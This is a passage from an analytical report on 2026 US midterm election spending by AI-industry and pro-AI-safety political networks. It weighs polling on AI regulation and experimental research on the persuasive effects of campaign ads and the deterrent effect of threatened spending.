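The amount of money candidates faced in their own races matters more to them. Bores was the only prominent supporter of AI regulation whom Leading the Future is known to have attacked on a large scale, and the groups supporting Bores outspent it by more than two to one. Andrews's race comes closest to the situation the article described, because Leading the Future spent more than $4 million supporting the other candidate and Public First has no reported spending there. Andrews won, but had campaigned against data centers rather than for stricter rules on AI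 developers.

The warning was still reasonable. In April, Leading the Future had far more money available than Public First had shown it could spend, and nobody could have known how much would go unspent. Some politicians may also have kept quiet about AI because they feared an attack that never came, and spending reports can't show that effect.

Unrestricted money from Anthropic probably would not have changed the results much. Tax rules already limited what Public First Action could spend on elections, and by the group's own figures, that limit was tighter than Anthropic's condition. The group also appears, from the same figures, to have been spending well below the limit. In November, when control of Congress was at stake, its network's largest known effort in a competitive race was the $600,000 it spent against Evans.

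If extra money could have changed any result, it was in New York, where Bores lost fairly narrowly. In the last two weeks of the race, the network was relying partly on large gifts from individual donors. This might mean that the nonprofit had little money left for elections, or equally that the network preferred gifts made directly to a super PAC, which don't count towards the nonprofit's tax limit. But pro-safety groups had already spent $19 million on this one House primary, and several million dollars' worth of further ads would have had to persuade people who had been seeing ads about Bores for months. If Bores had won, Congress would have gained a co-author of the RAISE Act instead of a co-sponsor.

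## Polls and experiments on political advertising

In warning that pro-safeguard candidates would be outgunned, Irwin assumed that campaign money wins votes. Brad Carson replied that the Public First network needs less money because the public already agrees with it. Polls do show broad support for regulating AI, but people who support a policy may not base their vote on it. Experiments suggest that ads change few votes in most general elections and more in primaries.

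### What the public wants

The 69% figure that Anthropic cited in February matches the result and wording of Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a telephone poll of 1,562 adults that was then ten months old. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". Fifteen percent said yes and 69% said no, including 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans.

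Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults the same question in March 2026, and 74% said the government was not doing enough, according to *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rise is only slightly larger than sampling error could explain. Other pollsters found similar attitudes with different questions. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds said the government had done "too little", according to MLex's *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*. An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

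None of these questions specified a law. Someone who wants more regulation may be thinking of chatbots for children, layoffs or fake videos, and have no opinion on whether developers should publish their safety tests. In Quinnipiac's 2025 poll, half of respondents said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI.

Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and asked about an issue closer to the networks' main dispute. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, they report that 62% of voters said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. The institute opposes preemption, but Toscano and Stone say they tried to word every question neutrally.

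### Why agreement may not change a vote

AI policy can change a person's vote only if that person knows the candidates disagree about it and cares about it more than all their other differences, including party. Toscano and Stone's survey suggests that AI did not yet matter that much to voters. Among parents who were registered voters, 38% worried about what AI would do to their children's job prospects, but 51% worried about health and 50% about crime.

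Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment. They told each respondent that a candidate in the respondent's district supported one of three policies: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centers. They chose the candidate's party and position at random. Respondents then said whether this position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

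Supporting liability helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, even among Trump voters. In the least pro-Trump states, Republican voters preferred Republican candidates who supported preemption.

Random assignment makes this good evidence about which positions are more popular. It is much weaker evidence about how people would vote, because the question named no opponent and drew attention only to AI. A Republican who dislikes preemption may still prefer a Republican who supports it to any Democrat. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching votes "with a grain of salt".

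This is a problem for Carson's argument, but Anthropic's restricted money could help with it. Anthropic said its second gift was meant to make voters care more about AI policy. Ads that do this could lead people to vote based on views they already share, even if the ads don't name a candidate.

### How voters react to AI money

A poll commissioned by Politico in April 2026 asked people to choose between hypothetical candidates with different backers. Respondents were much less likely to choose a candidate whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules, according to Viral Trends Report's *Poll* (2026), which reproduces Politico's article. This supports Carson because it suggests that voters distinguish between the two networks' aims. The polling firm, also called Public First, is independent of Carson's group.

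However, voters can react to a backer only if they know about it. Only 9% of respondents had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association. The largest group, 29%, wrongly thought oil and gas groups were the biggest spenders in the midterms.

A later survey by Guardrails Action, an advocacy group that opposes the AI industry's political spending, found more hostility among over 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centers.

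These numbers probably exaggerate the effect on votes. Hardly anyone tells a pollster that a donation from an unpopular industry makes a candidate more appealing. The question, as Landymore describes it, also concerns a donation to a candidate, which super PACs cannot legally make. The hostility could also hurt Public First's allies, because voters might regard its committees, which got some of their money from Anthropic's chief executive and staff, as AI super PACs.

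There is some academic evidence that disclosure weakens an ad. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack ads from unknown groups worked better than the same attacks from candidates, but lost that advantage when viewers learned who funded the groups. Both AI networks use committees with names that don't mention AI, such as American Mission and Defending Our Values.

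### What campaign ads do to votes

The best-known review of the evidence is Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). It combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones. In a typical field experiment, a campaign randomly chooses which voters get its mail, phone calls or visits, and researchers later compare those voters' preferences with the preferences of voters it did not contact. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect of such contact on candidate choice in general elections was zero.

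They did find that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. Campaigns could also persuade people months before a general election, though the effect had usually faded by election day. They had some success, too, when an opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who would object to it. Few of the experiments tested television ads, which account for much of what super PACs buy.

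For *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. About 34,000 people watched either campaign ads or an unrelated commercial. Across 49 campaign ads, the average effect on a candidate's favourability was 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions was about 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The effects were similar for positive and negative ads, and for supporters of different parties.

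Most viewers already had firm opinions of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so one more ad could do little to change them. Candidates for the House are usually much less familiar. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied elections from 2000 to 2018 and found that television ads had much larger effects in races for Congress and state offices than in presidential races. Among other methods, they compared neighbouring counties that saw different amounts of advertising because they were in different television markets. The study measured actual election results, though it wasn't a randomised experiment.

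Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's 2006 re-election campaign to randomise where and when it ran television ads. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but that the effect mostly disappeared within about a week. Early ads may therefore be good at introducing an unknown candidate, but a campaign that stops advertising can quickly lose the support it gained.

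In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed campaigns' own tests of 617 ads on more than half a million people. The differences in how well the ads worked were small but large enough to matter in a close race, so a group with less money can offset some of that disadvantage by testing its ads before running them.

### The races the two networks chose

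Based on these findings, Public First's smaller primary campaigns were a sensible use of money. It supported Republicans running against other Republicans in Texas, Alabama and Florida, so voters could not choose between them by party. The same money would probably have changed fewer votes in November.

Small effects can decide a close primary. If 100,000 people vote and a network's ads persuade 2% of them to switch from one leading candidate to the other, the margin changes by 4,000 votes. In a general election with 300,000 voters, an effect of 0.7 percentage points would change the margin by about 4,200 votes, far too few to change the result in the safe seats where Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money.

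The New York primary at first favoured advertising, with several Democrats competing for an open seat. As spending rose, both sides' ads reached the same voters, who by then knew more about the candidates. The last few million dollars spent for Bores probably persuaded far fewer people than the first few million.

Nobody has a reliable measure of the ads' effect in Bores's race. When the two networks had spent a total of $2.55 million on it, each gave Transformer a poll that seemed to show its side making a difference. Public First Action's poll had Bores at 20%, one point ahead of Lasher, but the other side's results were very different, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*.

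The experiments give Carson's argument some support. If most ads have small effects, a candidate can survive being outspent, and an opponent's unpopular position on AI is worth attacking. But public agreement helps Carson's side only when voters are thinking about AI. An industry super PAC can avoid the subject, as American Mission did in its ad for Chris Gober, or attack a supporter of regulation over something else.

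### Fear of being the next target

Experiments on voters also don't measure how money affects politicians before a campaign starts. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), Molly White said that one junior member was unlikely to have much effect on AI law, whoever won in New York. She thought a major purpose of the spending was "sending a message to other candidates" who might take a side on regulation.

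Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan give a formal version of this argument in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013). In their model, an interest group can reward a politician who supports it or threaten to fund the opponent of one who doesn't. If the threat works, the group never has to spend the money, so its visible contributions reflect only a small part of its influence. Chamon and Kaplan found that giving in House elections from 1984 to 1990 fitted several of the model's predictions, though such patterns can't show what any particular politician was afraid of.

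Suppose a member of Congress thinks that sponsoring an AI safety bill carries a 20% risk of a multimillion-dollar attack, and that the attack would reduce the chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. The expected loss is two points. If the member believes that an ally would pay for a defence that halves the effect of the attack, the expected loss falls to one point. These beliefs can affect the decision even if neither side spends anything.

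Both AI networks had the example of Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, in mind. In 2024 it spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running in California's Senate primary. Charles Duhigg's *Silicon Valley, the New Lobbying Monster* (2024), in The New Yorker, reported that the purpose was to frighten other politicians. A Fairshake affiliate then spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a longtime critic of crypto, who lost. CNBC reports that Fairshake spent $200 million in total on the 2024 elections and presents a major crypto bill as the result. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which set rules for digital currencies called stablecoins.

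Leading the Future has close ties to this earlier campaign. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026) points out that Josh Vlasto helps lead both Leading the Future and Fairshake, and that Andreessen Horowitz was a major donor to Fairshake before it funded Leading the Future. Claypool describes the crypto industry's method as using money to "discipline" politicians of both parties.

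It is hard to tell how much of crypto's success came from fear. Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won by about 11 points, so he might have lost even without Fairshake's spending. Trump and many Republicans also supported the industry, and their party controlled Congress in 2025. But a threat can work even if the money didn't cause the earlier defeat, as long as other politicians think it did.

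There is better evidence that politicians respond to money in another way, by giving donors more access. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group revealed that the people attending were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them. The experiment did not test fear of attack ads, but it shows that money can affect politicians' behavior without first influencing voters.

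### Did the threat work on AI?

Bores, whom Leading the Future attacked, had a reason to describe the spending as a threat. He told NOTUS, in *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, that $100 million was in effect a venture capital investment, because the returns to AI companies "could be trillions". Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the spending would "certainly" affect how members of Congress vote. Neither account identifies a politician who kept quiet about AI because of the money, though such a politician would have little reason to admit it.

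Many candidates were not deterred. After the June primaries, Axios described supporters of AI safety regulation as "far from silenced". Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor from July onwards, including 86% of the Senate races that forecasters rated toss-ups. One ad in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC.

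Tech Oversight campaigns against big technology companies, and it searched for terms as broad as "data center" and "surveillance", so its count shows that candidates were willing to criticise the industry, but not that they supported stricter rules for AI developers. A candidate could complain about electricity bills without becoming a target like Bores. Democrats were more than four times as likely as Republicans to use these messages. Fear of the industry's money may have had more effect on Republicans, and on less visible decisions such as whether to sponsor a bill.

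This strategy was also harder to use for AI than it had been for crypto. By late 2026 the AI industry was widely disliked, and its critics could hope for help from Public First. Few voters had cared much about crypto in 2024, and no comparable network had promised to defend crypto's critics.

### What the belief in Anthropic's money was worth

If fear of attack ads affects politicians, the mistaken belief that Anthropic was paying for campaigns had some value of its own, as Transformer argued. The belief persisted after Transformer's report. In June, Claypool still mentioned Anthropic's pledge when discussing election spending that did not appear in federal reports.

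The value was probably modest, because Public First Action had enough money from other donors to credibly promise help without Anthropic. Politicians would also have cared whether the group would choose to help them. Carson told CNBC in July that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, but it reportedly backed only 17 candidates.

The belief could also hurt the candidates it was supposed to protect, because an opponent could describe a candidate Public First supported as the choice of a giant AI company, and the polls suggest that many voters would dislike that. Lasher used a version of this argument on election night. The restriction gave Public First's candidates a partial answer, since Anthropic's own money could not pay for their ads, but Dario Amodei's personal gift made that answer less convincing.
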